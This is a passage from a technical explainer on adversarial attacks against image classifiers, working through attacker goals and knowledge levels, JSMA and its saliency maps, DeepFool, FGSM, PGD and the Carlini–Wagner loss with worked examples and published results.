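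With 222 unaltered images, 74 participants named the correct digit 95.3% of the time. Another 184 participants saw 1,707 images in which the attack had changed varying numbers of pixels. They were correct about 90% of the time when it had changed less than 14.29% of the pixels, and 71% of the time above that threshold. A third group of 203 saw 5,355 images in which the size of the change to each pixel varied. They were correct 95% of the time overall and about 90% of the time when each changed pixel moved by the full range. (The groups add up to 461, so some people presumably took part in more than one experiment.)

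The study is good evidence that most of this attack's images below the threshold kept their true label. The drop from 95.3% to 90% is small, and successful attacks changed only 4.02% of the pixels on average.

Papernot and colleagues write that "humans cannot perceive the perturbation", but they asked people which digit they saw, not whether the image looked altered. Their experiment doesn't show that the changes were invisible, because a person can easily notice dozens of white specks and still read a 4.

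The study also does not show that every image within the 14.29% threshold keeps its label, because the participants saw only images produced by one attack. That attack selected pixels for their effect on the network, not to form a different digit. But a short bar at the top of a handwritten 1 can turn it into a 7, and that takes perhaps 20 pixels, far fewer than the 112 that the threshold allows. Jacobsen and colleagues searched for such label-changing images under ℓ0 and showed them to 40 people, mixed with unaltered digits. For some of the altered images, the most common answer was a new digit.

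An average also mixes images that the attack made unrecognizable with images that were hard to recognize from the start. For *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), three members of the research group labelled 2,629 small photographs on which an attack had succeeded, along with the original of each. Comparing the two sets of labels makes it possible to separate these cases.

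Even the standard ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 may sometimes be large enough to change the label people give an image. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes two images that fooled a defended classifier within this budget, one of them a house that the classifier took for a road. A lecture audience, choosing from a short list of classes, consistently gave the same wrong answers as the classifier. Two selected images and a short list of options are weak evidence about how often this happens, but they show that this budget doesn't guarantee a constant label.

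### Four goals

The 2015 paper also classified attackers by their goals and their knowledge. It described four goals in words, which can be written as sets as follows. Here s is the class the classifier gives to x, assumed to be correct, t is a different class chosen by the attacker, and p_s is the probability the classifier gives to s.

| Goal | Successful inputs |
|---|---|
| Confidence reduction | C(x) = { x′ ∈ P(x) : p_s(x′) < p_s(x) } |
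| Misclassification | M(x) = { x′ ∈ P(x) : f(x′) ≠ s } |
| Targeted misclassification | T(t) = { x′ : f(x′) = t and c(x′) ≠ t } |
| Source/target misclassification | S(x, t) = { x′ ∈ P(x) : f(x′) = t } |

In targeted misclassification, the attacker has no starting input and might create a pattern of specks that the network labels as a 3. The condition c(x′) ≠ t excludes genuine pictures of a 3. In source/target misclassification, the attacker alters an existing image, say of a 7, until the network labels it as a 3. Later work usually calls this second goal a targeted attack, and Serban and colleagues merge the two goals.

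The sets are related in four ways:

- S(x, t) ⊆ M(x), because t differs from s.
- M(x) is the union of S(x, t) over all classes t other than s.
- S(x, t) ⊆ T(t), if no allowed change turns x into a genuine example of t.
- M(x) ⊆ C(x), if p_s(x) is above 1/2. Once another class has the highest probability, s can have at most 1/2.

The four goals don't form a single scale from easy to hard. T(t) contains meaningless patterns far from x, and M(x) contains errors in classes other than t, so neither set includes the other. When the third condition holds, the set for source/target misclassification lies inside both, so that goal is at least as hard as either of the other two.

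The second relation affects how to read success rates. With ten digits, M(x) is the union of nine source/target sets. Papernot and colleagues' attack reached the chosen class in 97.1% of its attempts, each of which paired one image with one target. The network withstood misclassification on an image only if all nine attempts failed, which can have happened for at most 2.9% of the images. Bastani and colleagues use the same relation to compute r(x) as the smallest of the distances to the separate wrong classes.

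The first relation can be used to check experiments. If a defence appears more robust against misclassification than against source/target attacks, the search for misclassifications must have missed some, because every source/target success is also a misclassification. Gilmer and colleagues call such a result a hardness inversion and regard it as a sign that the evaluation was incomplete.

### Five levels of knowledge

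Papernot and colleagues list five levels of knowledge. By "architecture" they mean the network's design together with its trained weights.

| Level | Can compute f at chosen inputs | Can compute derivatives of f | Has training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data and architecture | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Architecture | Yes | Yes | No |
| Training data | No | No | Similar data |
| Oracle | Yes, by querying | No | No |
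| Samples | No | No | No, only recorded inputs and outputs |

Their attack needs the architecture level, because it uses the derivatives of the network's outputs. Score-based and label-only attacks need only the oracle level.

The 2015 paper describes the list as "loosely organized" by decreasing strength, and parts of it form a ranking. An attacker who has the architecture can run the network and so answer any query that an oracle could. An attacker with an oracle can collect pairs of inputs and outputs, like an attacker who has only samples, but can also choose the inputs.

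Neither the training-data level nor the oracle level is always better for the attacker. An attacker with similar data can train a copy of the classifier and attack the copy, but cannot check whether the result works on the original. An oracle lets the attacker check any input, but the attacker may then have no data for training a copy. Which level is better depends on how many queries the oracle answers and how well attacks on a copy work on the original. In Biggio and colleagues' PDF experiment, a copy trained on 100 files was almost as useful as the original, and ten queries to an oracle would probably have helped much less.

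The top two levels differ less than they appear to, because the weights and design completely determine f. The training data therefore adds no information about which inputs the classifier gets wrong, though it might help the attacker find good starting inputs.

### Knowledge and the adversarial set

The definition of A(x) depends on the classifier, the allowed changes and the goal, but not on the attacker's knowledge. Dreossi and colleagues likewise define an adversarial input by three constraints and describe the attacker's access to the model separately.

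In the earlier threshold example, the classifier outputs 1 for inputs of 0.5 or more, and the adversarial set for a starting point of 0.3 and a radius of 0.25 is [0.5, 0.55], regardless of what the attacker knows. An attacker who knows the threshold can submit 0.5 immediately. An attacker who can only submit random allowed inputs has a one-in-ten chance of success with each query. An attacker who has seen only that 0.4 gives 0 and 0.7 gives 1 cannot tell whether any allowed input will work.

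Hiding a model's weights does not change its robust accuracy, which depends only on whether adversarial inputs exist. It may still protect a system in practice by making those inputs harder to find, but this protection can disappear if the weights leak. An attacker who knows the whole model can run every attack that needs only queries. If a defence seems to withstand this attacker better than one limited to queries, the attack that used the extra knowledge was poor.

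All this assumes a fixed classifier f. If the defender retrains f, the adversarial set changes, so Gilmer and colleagues ask who moves first. If the attacker moves first and generates inputs by a method that doesn't depend on the defender's model, the defender can collect examples and train a new classifier on them. An attacker who knows the new model can then look for its remaining errors. Over several rounds, knowledge therefore also affects which classifier the attacker faces.

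The 2025 NIST taxonomy differs in covering attacks on training and privacy as well as evasion, and in separating what attackers can do from what they know. Vassilev and colleagues list six capabilities, of which only control of the test data determines P(x). Control of the training data, the model or the source code lets an attacker change f, and therefore the adversarial set. The fifth capability concerns whether the attacker can alter training labels. The sixth is query access, which the 2015 paper treated as the oracle level. It helps the attacker find members of the adversarial set but doesn't change the set.

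The NIST taxonomy replaces the five levels of attacker knowledge with three broad classes. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, a black-box attacker knows little or nothing but may have query access, and a gray-box attacker falls in between. This avoids ranking the training-data level against the architecture level, since both can count as gray-box. However, the taxonomy classifies the architecture level inconsistently. Its general definition of white-box includes knowledge of the training data, so an attacker who has only the design and weights is gray-box, but its section on evasion calls the same attacker white-box. White-box is the more useful label for evasion because the training data has no effect on the adversarial set of a network whose weights the attacker already knows.

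## Attacks that use the derivative of every output with respect to every input

Papernot and colleagues' 2015 attack differentiates the network itself, computing how fast each output changes as each input feature increases. They describe the attack as computing "a direct mapping from the input to the output". Earlier attacks on neural networks differentiated the training loss, which combines all the outputs into one number.

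The derivatives are accurate only near the input at which the attacker computes them, so the attack recomputes them after every change. The phrase "direct mapping" wrongly suggests that they describe the whole network. Papernot and colleagues also call their approach much more powerful than gradient descent on a loss. The derivatives contain more information than the gradient of any loss, which is a weighted sum of them, but the attack uses little of the extra information.

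### Computing the Jacobian

Write Fⱼ for output j of the network, which can be either a logit or a probability. The Jacobian J is the table of all the derivatives:

Jⱼᵢ = ∂Fⱼ/∂xᵢ

Row j is the gradient of one output, and column i shows how one feature affects all the outputs. With ten classes and 784 pixels, the table has 7,840 entries. For a small change δ,

F(x + δ) ≈ F(x) + Jδ

Papernot and colleagues call the Jacobian the "forward derivative" because they compute it from the first layer to the last. Layer k turns the previous layer's values hₖ₋₁ into

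hₖ = g(Wₖhₖ₋₁ + bₖ)

where Wₖ contains the layer's weights, bₖ is a list of constants, and g is the activation function, which acts on each neuron separately. The chain rule gives

∂hₖ/∂xᵢ = g′(Wₖhₖ₋₁ + bₖ) ⊙ (Wₖ ∂hₖ₋₁/∂xᵢ)

where ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. At the input layer, the derivative is 1 for feature i and 0 for every other feature. Applying the formula to each layer in turn produces column i of the Jacobian.

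Take a network with two features, two hidden neurons and two logits:

h₁ = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

z₁ = h₁ + 3h₂

z₂ = h₂ − h₁

At x = (1, 0.5), neuron h₁ has value 1.5 and derivatives (2, −1). Neuron h₂ receives −0.5, so its value and both its derivatives are 0. The logits z₁ and z₂ are therefore 1.5 and −1.5, with gradients (2, −1) and (−2, 1). Raising x₁ by 0.1 raises z₁ by 0.2 and lowers z₂ by 0.2.

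The Jacobian can be computed forwards or backwards with the same result, but working forwards takes more computation for images. Each forward pass produces one column and takes about as much computation as running the network once, according to the documentation of JAX, a software library for computing derivatives. An MNIST image would need 784 passes. Backpropagation starts from an output and produces one row per pass, so it needs only ten passes, one for each class. *Automatic Differentiation of Algorithms for Machine Learning* (2014) gives the general rule that the amount of computation grows with the number of inputs in the forward direction and with the number of outputs in the backward direction.

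### A network that computes AND

Papernot and colleagues first demonstrated the idea on a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, two hidden neurons and one output. They trained it to compute logical AND, so the output should be 1 if both inputs round to 1, and 0 otherwise. After training, the output is close to 0 in one part of the input square and close to 1 in another, with a steep slope between them. The derivative of the output with respect to x₂ is large on this slope and almost zero elsewhere.

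The network outputs 0.11 for the input (1, 0.37) and 0.95 for (1, 0.43). Both inputs round to (1, 0), so the correct output is 0 for both, and the second input is adversarial. The paper prints the change in the input as 0.05, but it is 0.06. The output rises by 0.84 over that distance, an average slope of 14.

"The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings" concludes that flat regions, such as the one around (1, 0), are more resistant to attack. This is true only if the attacker is limited to small changes. An attacker who may change x₂ by 0.43 can move from (1, 0) to (1, 0.43) and cause the same error.

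### The saliency map and the attack loop

To make the network output a target class t, the attacker wants Fₜ to rise and the other outputs to fall. Papernot and colleagues score each feature with an adversarial saliency map, which they adapted from a tool for visualising how a classifier uses an image. For each feature, let

aᵢ = ∂Fₜ/∂xᵢ

bᵢ = the sum of ∂Fⱼ/∂xᵢ over all classes j other than t

The score for increasing feature i is then

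Sᵢ = 0 if aᵢ < 0 or bᵢ > 0

Sᵢ = aᵢ · |bᵢ| otherwise

With three features, the scores might be:

| Feature | Target derivative a | Summed derivative of the others b | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −3 | 6 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | −1 | −4 | 0 |

Increasing feature 1 raises the target class's output and lowers the other classes' outputs. Feature 2 scores 0 because increasing it also raises the other classes' outputs, and feature 3 scores 0 because increasing it lowers the target's output. A second map scores decreases in each feature by reversing the signs in both conditions.

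The attack, which later papers call the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), repeats these steps:

1. Compute the Jacobian at the current input.
2. Use the saliency map to choose which pixels to change.
3. Change them by a fixed amount θ. In the main experiments θ was +1, which turns a pixel fully white.
4. Remove any chosen pixel that has reached 0 or 1 from the search.
5. Stop if the network outputs t, if the attack has reached its limit on changed pixels, or if no pixels are left.

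### Why the attack picks pixels in pairs

The saliency map is too strict for single pixels. In the table, increasing feature 3 lowers the target output by 1 and the others by 4. With only one other class, this would narrow the gap between the two outputs, but feature 3 still scores 0.

Papernot and colleagues therefore add the derivatives for two pixels before applying the conditions. In their example, one pixel has a = 5 and b = 0.1, and the other has a = −0.5 and b = −6. Each pixel scores 0 alone, but their sums are a = 4.5 and b = −5.9, which give a score of 26.55. In the table above, features 1 and 2 score highest as a pair, at 3 × 2.5 = 7.5, compared with 7 for features 1 and 3.

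This reasoning applies to logits, which Papernot and colleagues used in their implementation because softmax can make the derivatives extreme. Probabilities add up to 1, so when the target's probability rises, the total for the other classes falls by the same amount. With probabilities, therefore, b = −a, and a feature that helps the target scores a². The best pair is the two pixels with the largest target derivatives, which the attacker can find without comparing pairs. *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack* (Wiyatno and Xu, 2018) writes the map with probabilities and still gives strictness as the reason for using pairs, although strictness cannot be a problem when the map uses probabilities.

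It is unclear which version works better on ordinary networks. Papernot and colleagues got better results with logits. Carlini and Wagner found little difference on MNIST when they used the easiest target class for each image. The attack changed an average of 20 pixels with logits and 17 with probabilities. Wiyatno and Xu also used the easiest class and the same network design, but their averages were 52 pixels with logits and 18 with probabilities. The gap between the two logit figures suggests that details of the implementation or training matter a lot.

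### The MNIST results

Papernot and colleagues attacked a version of LeNet, an early network for reading handwritten digits. They tried to turn each of 30,000 MNIST images into each of the other nine digits, and 97.10% of these 270,000 attempts succeeded. Successful attempts changed an average of 4.02% of the pixels, or about 32 of 784. Each attempt took less than a second.

Darkening pixels worked less well, succeeding in 64.7% of 9,000 attempts with an average change of 3.62%. The researchers suggest that removing pixels leaves the network with less information to recognise a digit. Another likely reason is that most of an MNIST image is already black, so there is less to darken. However, with no limit on the number of pixels and the easiest target for each image, Wiyatno and Xu's darkening attack always succeeded on MNIST.

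The 97% figure also depends on the network. *Probabilistic Jacobian-based Saliency Maps Attacks* (Combey, Loison and colleagues, 2020) reports attacks on another LeNet with the same limit of 14.5% of the pixels. JSMA succeeded in only 87.34% of attempts on the test images. On a second, slightly less accurate LeNet, it succeeded in 96.7%. Combey and colleagues attribute the difference to the quality of the networks. But an improved version of the attack succeeded in 98.68% of attempts on the first network, so in most of the cases where JSMA failed there, an adversarial input existed within the limit and JSMA didn't find it.

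### Hardness and adversarial distance

Images of 1, 7 and 9 were easy to turn into other digits, while 0, 2 and 8 were hard. The digits 1 and 7 were hard to reach as targets, while 0, 8 and 9 were easy. Papernot and colleagues tracked the class probabilities during the attack and found that images in the difficult pairs of original and target digits needed more changes to leave their original class. After that, reaching the target took about the same amount of change for all pairs.

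To compare pairs of classes, they defined the hardness of turning class s into class t as

H(s, t) = ∫ ε(s, t, τ) dτ

where τ is the success rate and ε is the average share of pixels changed at that success rate. They estimated the integral by running the attack with nine different limits, from 0.3% to 38.3% of the pixels.

Suppose three limits give success rates of 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0, with average changes of 1%, 2% and 4%. The area under the line through these points is

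0.4 × 1.5% + 0.4 × 3% = 1.8%

Suppose that another pair starts the same way but its success rate never rises above 0.6. Its hardness is only 0.6%, although it is harder to attack. The measure therefore compares pairs fairly only if they reach similar success rates. That may have been roughly true for most pairs in these experiments, since the overall success rate was about 97%.

Hardness requires running the attack many times, so Papernot and colleagues also wanted a quick prediction for a single image. Their adversarial distance is

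A(x, t) = 1 − (share of features with a positive saliency score)

"The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings" defines adversarial distance as one minus the fraction of input features with a positive score in the first saliency map. In the example with scores (6, 0, 0), it is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67. A value near 1 means that few features help the attacker, so the attack should be difficult. The paper proposes the smallest adversarial distance over a large set of images and targets as a robustness score for the whole network.

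For 1,000 images, the average adversarial distances of the class pairs showed a pattern similar to the pairs' hardness. But both measures come from the same attack, so the similarity is weak evidence of how well an image would withstand a better attack. The adversarial distance also ignores the size of the scores and doesn't measure how far away the nearest error is, so it isn't a distance in the usual sense. If the map uses probabilities and all the derivatives round to zero, the adversarial distance is 1 for every image, even if adversarial inputs lie nearby.

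### Greedy steps and full-size changes

JSMA never reverses a change, so a pixel it has turned white counts towards the limit even if later changes make it unnecessary. Carlini and Wagner's ℓ0 attack instead starts with every pixel free to change and repeatedly rules out the one that contributes least. With random target classes on MNIST, it changed 16 pixels on average, compared with 56 for the logit version of JSMA.

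The difference is also visible in attacks that start from a completely black image. When Papernot and colleagues ran JSMA this way, the results for 0, 2, 3 and 5 clearly looked like the target digit. Carlini and Wagner repeated the experiment with their own attacks, and none of the digits were recognisable. Since the network could assign the target class without recognisable shapes, the shapes in the earlier results were partly a product of JSMA's inefficient search.

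Another problem is that a derivative describes a small change, while JSMA moves a pixel all the way to white. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) bounds the resulting error. Suppose a grey-scale pixel changes from 0 to 1, and the slope of the correct class's lead over the other classes changes at a rate of at most λ along the way. The actual change in the lead can then differ from the predicted change by up to λ/2. If the predicted change is −0.3 and λ is 1, the actual change lies between −0.8 and 0.2, so the step may increase the lead.

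The paper also tests the predictions on classifiers for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, and ImageNet, which has larger photographs in 1,000 classes. The correlation between the predicted and actual effects of adding a pixel was 0.10 to 0.28 on nine defended CIFAR-10 classifiers, −0.09 on an undefended one, and −0.21 to 0.04 on five ImageNet classifiers. The predictions may have been better on the 2015 network, which is smaller.

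This paper's attack uses the gradient to choose candidate swaps between changed and unchanged pixels, and keeps a swap only if the loss improves. Without this check, the attack failed on 9.1 to 29.2 percentage points more of the images. JSMA has no such check and cannot restore a pixel once it has changed it.

### Cost and saturated outputs

The number of entries in the full Jacobian is the number of features times the number of classes, or about 268 million for a 299 × 299 colour image and 1,000 classes. The number of feature pairs that the attack must compare at every step grows even faster. An MNIST image has 306,936 pairs of pixels, while the larger image has about 36 billion pairs of colour values. Papernot and colleagues saw no reason why their method should do badly on larger networks. Carlini and Wagner found that the pair search made the attack impossible to run on ImageNet, and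 that its success rate fell dramatically without the search.

JSMA can avoid some of this computation, even though it is described in terms of the whole Jacobian. Its saliency map depends only on the target output's gradient and the sum of the other outputs' gradients. Backpropagation can compute each of these in one pass, regardless of the number of classes. If the outputs are probabilities, the target's gradient is enough, and the attack doesn't need to search over pairs of input features.

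The probability version fails when the network's outputs are saturated, meaning almost exactly 0 or 1. With two classes, the derivative of a probability p with respect to its own logit is p(1 − p). If the logits differ by 10, this is about 0.00005. If they differ by 110, it is about 10⁻⁴⁸, which rounds to zero in 32-bit floating point, so the saliency map is zero everywhere.

Wiyatno and Xu tested this on networks trained with defensive distillation, a defence that makes the logits much larger. On MNIST, the probability version of JSMA succeeded on 0.1% of the images and the logit version on all of them. Carlini and Wagner, however, found that both versions failed against this defence. They say the logit version fails because it gives every class equal importance. If a pixel raises the target's logit by 10 but raises the logit of the least likely class by 15, the attack may reject the pixel,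 even though the network has no chance of predicting the least likely class. Wiyatno and Xu note that their result conflicts with Carlini and Wagner's but don't explain why.

### Improved saliency maps

Combey and colleagues start from the same flaw, which is that JSMA gives equal weight to every class except the target. If the target is class 2 and the probabilities are 0.5 for class 1, 0.49 for class 2, 0.01 for class 3 and 0 for all the others, only class 1 is more probable than the target, but JSMA gives it no more weight than the remaining classes.

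Their Weighted JSMA multiplies each competing class's derivative by its current probability. The weights come from differentiating the logarithm of the target's probability:

∂ log pₜ/∂xᵢ = (1 − pₜ) ∂zₜ/∂xᵢ − Σ pₖ ∂zₖ/∂xᵢ

where the sum is over all classes k other than t. Imagine a pixel that raises the target's logit by 2, lowers that of class 1 by 3 and raises that of class 4 by 4. The unweighted sum for the other classes is +1, so JSMA rejects the pixel. The weighted sum is 0.5 × (−3) + 0 × 4 = −1.5, so Weighted JSMA gives the pixel a score of 3.

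A further version, Taylor JSMA, also multiplies each derivative by the amount the pixel can still increase. A pixel at 0.9 can rise by only 0.1, so even a large derivative there has little effect.

Combey and colleagues compared the attacks on test images that the networks classified correctly. Each attack could change up to 14.5% of the features on MNIST and 3.7% on CIFAR-10, which allowed the same number of steps on both:

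| Attack | MNIST success | Features changed | CIFAR-10 success | Features changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA | 87.34% | 44.6 | 84.91% | 46.1 |
| Weighted JSMA | 96.98% | 38.1 | 94.99% | 38.8 |
| Taylor JSMA | 98.68% | 35.5 | 96.96% | 37.5 |

Carlini and Wagner's ℓ0 attack changed fewer features, an average of 25 on 100 CIFAR-10 images, and succeeded in 99.89% of attempts. But it took about an hour and a half to produce nine adversarial images, compared with 100 seconds for the new attacks.

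Retraining also appears less effective as a defence when it is tested with the better maps. Combey and colleagues added 20,000 JSMA images to the MNIST training set and trained a new network. JSMA's success rate fell to 77.94%, but Taylor JSMA succeeded in 85.08% of attempts.

Wiyatno and Xu removed the need to choose a target. Their non-targeted version lowers the output for the true class. Their Maximal JSMA considers every class and both brightening and darkening, then changes the highest-scoring pair of pixels at each step. It fooled the MNIST network on every image by changing 14.9 pixels on average. This figure isn't comparable with the 32 pixels from 2015, because that was an average over all nine targets.

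They also tried steps of 0.1 instead of 1, with a cap of 0.5 on the change to any pixel. The average ℓ2 size of the changes fell from 3.04 to 1.71, but the number of changed pixels rose from 14.9 to 31.5. Full-size steps therefore suit an attacker who wants to change few features, but not one who wants a small ℓ2 change.

The saliency map remains a weak point of the original attack, which ranked 32nd among the ℓ0 attacks in *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (2022). Researchers still use JSMA outside image recognition. For example, *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2025) uses it to change the most salient feature in small steps.

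### DeepFool

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, use the same derivatives to look for the smallest ℓ2 change that alters the label. They start from a case with an exact solution. A linear classifier with two classes computes f(x) = w·x + b and decides by the sign of f. The nearest point on its boundary lies straight along w, and the change needed to reach it is

r = −f(x) w / ‖w‖₂²

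For example, let f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 2.5 and x = (0.6, 0.8). Then f(x) = 2.5 and ‖w‖₂² = 25, so r = (−0.3, −0.4), which has length 0.5. The new point (0.3, 0.4) lies on the boundary.

With more classes, each competing class k has its own boundary with the current class s. DeepFool treats the network as linear around the current point and estimates the distance to each boundary as

|Fₖ − Fₛ| / ‖∇Fₖ − ∇Fₛ‖₂

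DeepFool then steps to the decision boundary it estimates is nearest, which may not be the boundary with the second-highest-scoring class. If class 2's score is 1 below the current class's and the difference between their gradients has length 1, the estimated distance is 1. If class 3's score is 2 below but the gradient difference has length 4, the estimated distance is only 0.5, so DeepFool moves towards class 3. Unlike JSMA, DeepFool needs each row of the Jacobian separately.

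Because a real network is not linear, the step usually misses the boundary. DeepFool recomputes the derivatives and repeats the procedure until the label changes. It then multiplies the total change by 1.02 to push the point across the boundary. The ℓ∞ version divides by the ℓ1 norm of the gradient difference instead and moves every feature by the same amount.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured the average size of the change relative to the image's ℓ2 norm. For a LeNet on MNIST, the average was 0.20 with DeepFool and 0.25 with Szegedy and colleagues' method. For a larger CIFAR-10 network, the averages were 0.023 and 0.024, but DeepFool took about 1 second per image and the older method took more than 50.

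The DeepFool paper acknowledges that its method may not find the smallest change, but says the results are believed to be close. Carlini and Wagner later found smaller changes, with an average ℓ2 size of 1.36 on MNIST, compared with 2.11 for DeepFool, and 0.17 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.85. An evaluation that relied on DeepFool would therefore have overestimated the distance to the nearest error about fivefold on that CIFAR-10 network.

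*Revisiting DeepFool* (2023) identifies one reason DeepFool may not find the smallest adversarial change. The shortest path to a smooth boundary meets it at a right angle, since otherwise a nearby point on the boundary would be closer. Under certain conditions, DeepFool's steps are guaranteed to reach the boundary, but not to meet it at a right angle. The paper's SuperDeepFool adds a projection step that turns the change towards the direction perpendicular to the boundary.

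SparseFool adapts DeepFool to attacks that change few pixels. It approximates the decision boundary as flat and uses the ℓ1 norm to keep the number of changed pixels low (*A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks*, 2025). It shares JSMA's problem with large changes to single pixels, because it predicts their effect from a local approximation.

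## Attacks that use the gradient of a single loss

JSMA and DeepFool use the derivatives of the network's separate outputs. Most other attacks with access to the model combine the outputs into a single number, the loss, and follow its gradient. By the chain rule, both approaches use the same derivatives. Papernot and colleagues nevertheless presented them as opposites, writing that earlier research "used output variations to find corresponding input perturbations", while their own method, JSMA, worked from the input to the output.

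### The loss gradient as a weighted sum

The loss depends on the input only through the logits. When feature i increases slightly, logit zⱼ changes at the rate ∂zⱼ/∂xᵢ, and each unit of change in zⱼ changes the loss by ∂L/∂zⱼ. Adding up the effects over all the classes gives

∂L/∂xᵢ = Σⱼ (∂L/∂zⱼ)(∂zⱼ/∂xᵢ)

The second factor is an entry of the Jacobian, so the loss gradient is a weighted sum of the Jacobian's rows. The choice of loss determines the weights.

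For the cross-entropy loss with target class t, the loss is

L = −log pₜ = log(exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₘ)) − zₜ

and differentiating it gives a weight of pⱼ for every class j other than the target and pₜ − 1 for the target. The weights always add up to zero.

This example uses the three features from the saliency-map table in the previous section. The classes are A, B and the target T, and the network currently predicts A.

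| Class | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −4 | 1 | −1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| B | 1 | −0.5 | −3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| T | 2 | 1 | −1 | 0.1 | −0.9 |
| Loss gradient | −4.4 | −0.3 | −0.4 | | |

For feature 1, the sum is 0.7 × (−4) + 0.2 × 1 − 0.9 × 2 = −4.4. All three slopes are negative, so increasing any feature lowers the loss. An attack that lowers the loss by moving every feature by the same amount, using the sign of each slope to choose the direction, would raise all three. The saliency map gives the features scores of 6, 0 and 0, so an attack based on it would select only the first.

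This difference comes mainly from the norm. An ℓ∞ budget limits how much each feature can change but not how many features change, while an ℓ0 budget limits only how many change. *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* adapts loss-gradient attacks to ℓ0 by moving only the feature with the steepest slope, which is again feature 1.

If the logits kept changing at these rates, raising all three features together would make T the predicted class once each had risen by about 0.32. Feature 1 alone would have to rise by about 0.69, because B's logit would pass A's first and T's would then have to pass B's. Raising all three features is the smaller change under ℓ∞, and raising only feature 1 is smaller under ℓ0.

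The weighted sum discards information. Features 2 and 3 change the logits of A and T by equal amounts, so they don't narrow the gap between those two classes. They lower the loss only by making B less likely relative to T. An attacker who has only the three slopes cannot tell this from them. But the gradient takes less computation than the separate rows, because backpropagation can start from the weights 0.7, 0.2 and −0.9 and produce the whole sum in one pass.

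### The fast gradient sign method

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y))

Here y is the true label, so the step increases the loss. In a targeted attack, the loss uses the target class and the step has a minus sign. No feature moves by more than ε, so the result is inside the ℓ∞ ball, and the attacker only has to clip it to the valid range.

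For a linear function w·x, this step raises the output as much as any step within the budget can. Changing feature i by δᵢ adds wᵢδᵢ to the output, which is at most ε|wᵢ|, and the step reaches this maximum for every feature. With n features whose weights have average magnitude m, the output rises by εmn. For 784 pixels, weights of magnitude 0.1 and a change of 0.1 per pixel, the rise is 7.84. Changes of the same size with random signs mostly cancel and typically shift the output by only about 0.28. This helps explain why Szegedy and colleagues' networks withstood far more random noise than adversarial change.

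FGSM therefore finds the worst allowed change for logistic regression, a linear classifier with two classes. One such model had an error rate of 1.6% when telling handwritten 3s from 7s, and FGSM raised it to 99% with a budget of 0.25. With the same budget, FGSM made a neural network misclassify 89.4% of MNIST digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong answers.

A single step works less well when the attacker wants a particular wrong class. Carlini and Wagner chose target classes at random and let FGSM use whatever budget worked for each image. They compared it with an iterative version that takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient each time:

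| Dataset | FGSM success | Iterative success |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 42% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | 51% | 100% |
| ImageNet | 2% | 99% |

These networks had no defences, so the failures came from trusting one gradient over too long a step.

### Projected gradient descent

The best-known iterative attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used both to test networks and to train more robust ones. It starts at a random point in the perturbation set and repeats

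x⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = Π( x⁽ᵏ⁾ + α · sign(∇L(x⁽ᵏ⁾, y)) )

where α is the step size and Π moves the point back into the perturbation set if the step has left it. (The attack climbs the loss. The name refers to descent on the negative of the loss.)

For an ℓ∞ budget, the projection clips each feature to within ε of its starting value and then to the valid range. Suppose the budget is 0.03 and a pixel that started at 0.50 is now at 0.525. A step of 0.01 takes it to 0.535, and the projection returns it to 0.53. For an ℓ2 budget, the projection multiplies the whole change δ by ε/‖δ‖₂ whenever its length exceeds ε.

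PGD can stop at a point where the loss isn't the highest in the ball. *On Neural Network approximation of ideal adversarial attack* (2023) studies a continuous version of the attack, in which the input flows along the projected gradient. The flow stops where the gradient is zero or points straight out of the ball. A point with zero gradient may be a local maximum or a saddle point. At a saddle point the loss still rises in some directions, so the paper adds a small push near each one, in the direction in which the loss curves upwards most.

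In practice, attackers restart PGD from several random points. Mądry and colleagues did this 100,000 times for each of a few test images. The end points were about as far apart as random points in the ball, but their losses were very similar, with no extreme outliers. They accepted that isolated higher maxima might exist, but conjectured that no attack using only gradients of the loss would find much higher losses than PGD does.

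They also concluded that a network that withstands PGD should withstand every other attack that relies on gradients. This doesn't follow from the conjecture because, as in the earlier example with two points, the input with the higher cross-entropy loss may be the one that gets the right label. *SDM* gives a real case with two altered versions of one image:

| Altered image | True class | Most likely wrong class | Cross-entropy loss | Attack |
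|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30.25% | 20.24% | 1.196 | Fails |
| Second | 34.74% | 57.45% | 1.057 | Succeeds |

The paper's proposed attack, also called SDM, first lowers the probability of the true class. It then suppresses the second, third and later classes in the ranking, in several stages, so that the leading wrong class gains probability. On a defended CIFAR-10 network, SDM succeeded on 2.24% of the images after 500 steps of PGD had failed on them. As the conjecture would suggest, PGD's failed attempts on these images had a higher average loss (1.19) than SDM's successes (1.03).

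### The Carlini–Wagner loss

Carlini and Wagner look for the smallest change that produces a target class, as Szegedy and colleagues did, but replace the cross-entropy loss with a difference of logits:

minimise ‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · max( max_{i≠t} zᵢ(x′) − zₜ(x′), −κ )

The difference is positive until the target has the highest logit. If κ is zero, the second term becomes constant once the target's logit equals the highest competing logit, and the search then only shrinks the change. A larger κ makes the attack continue until the target's logit exceeds the others by at least κ. In the chain rule, the loss gives a weight of 1 to the strongest competing class, −1 to the target and 0 to the others. In the worked example its gradient is (−6, 0, 0), which is zero for the two features that don't narrow the gap between A and T.

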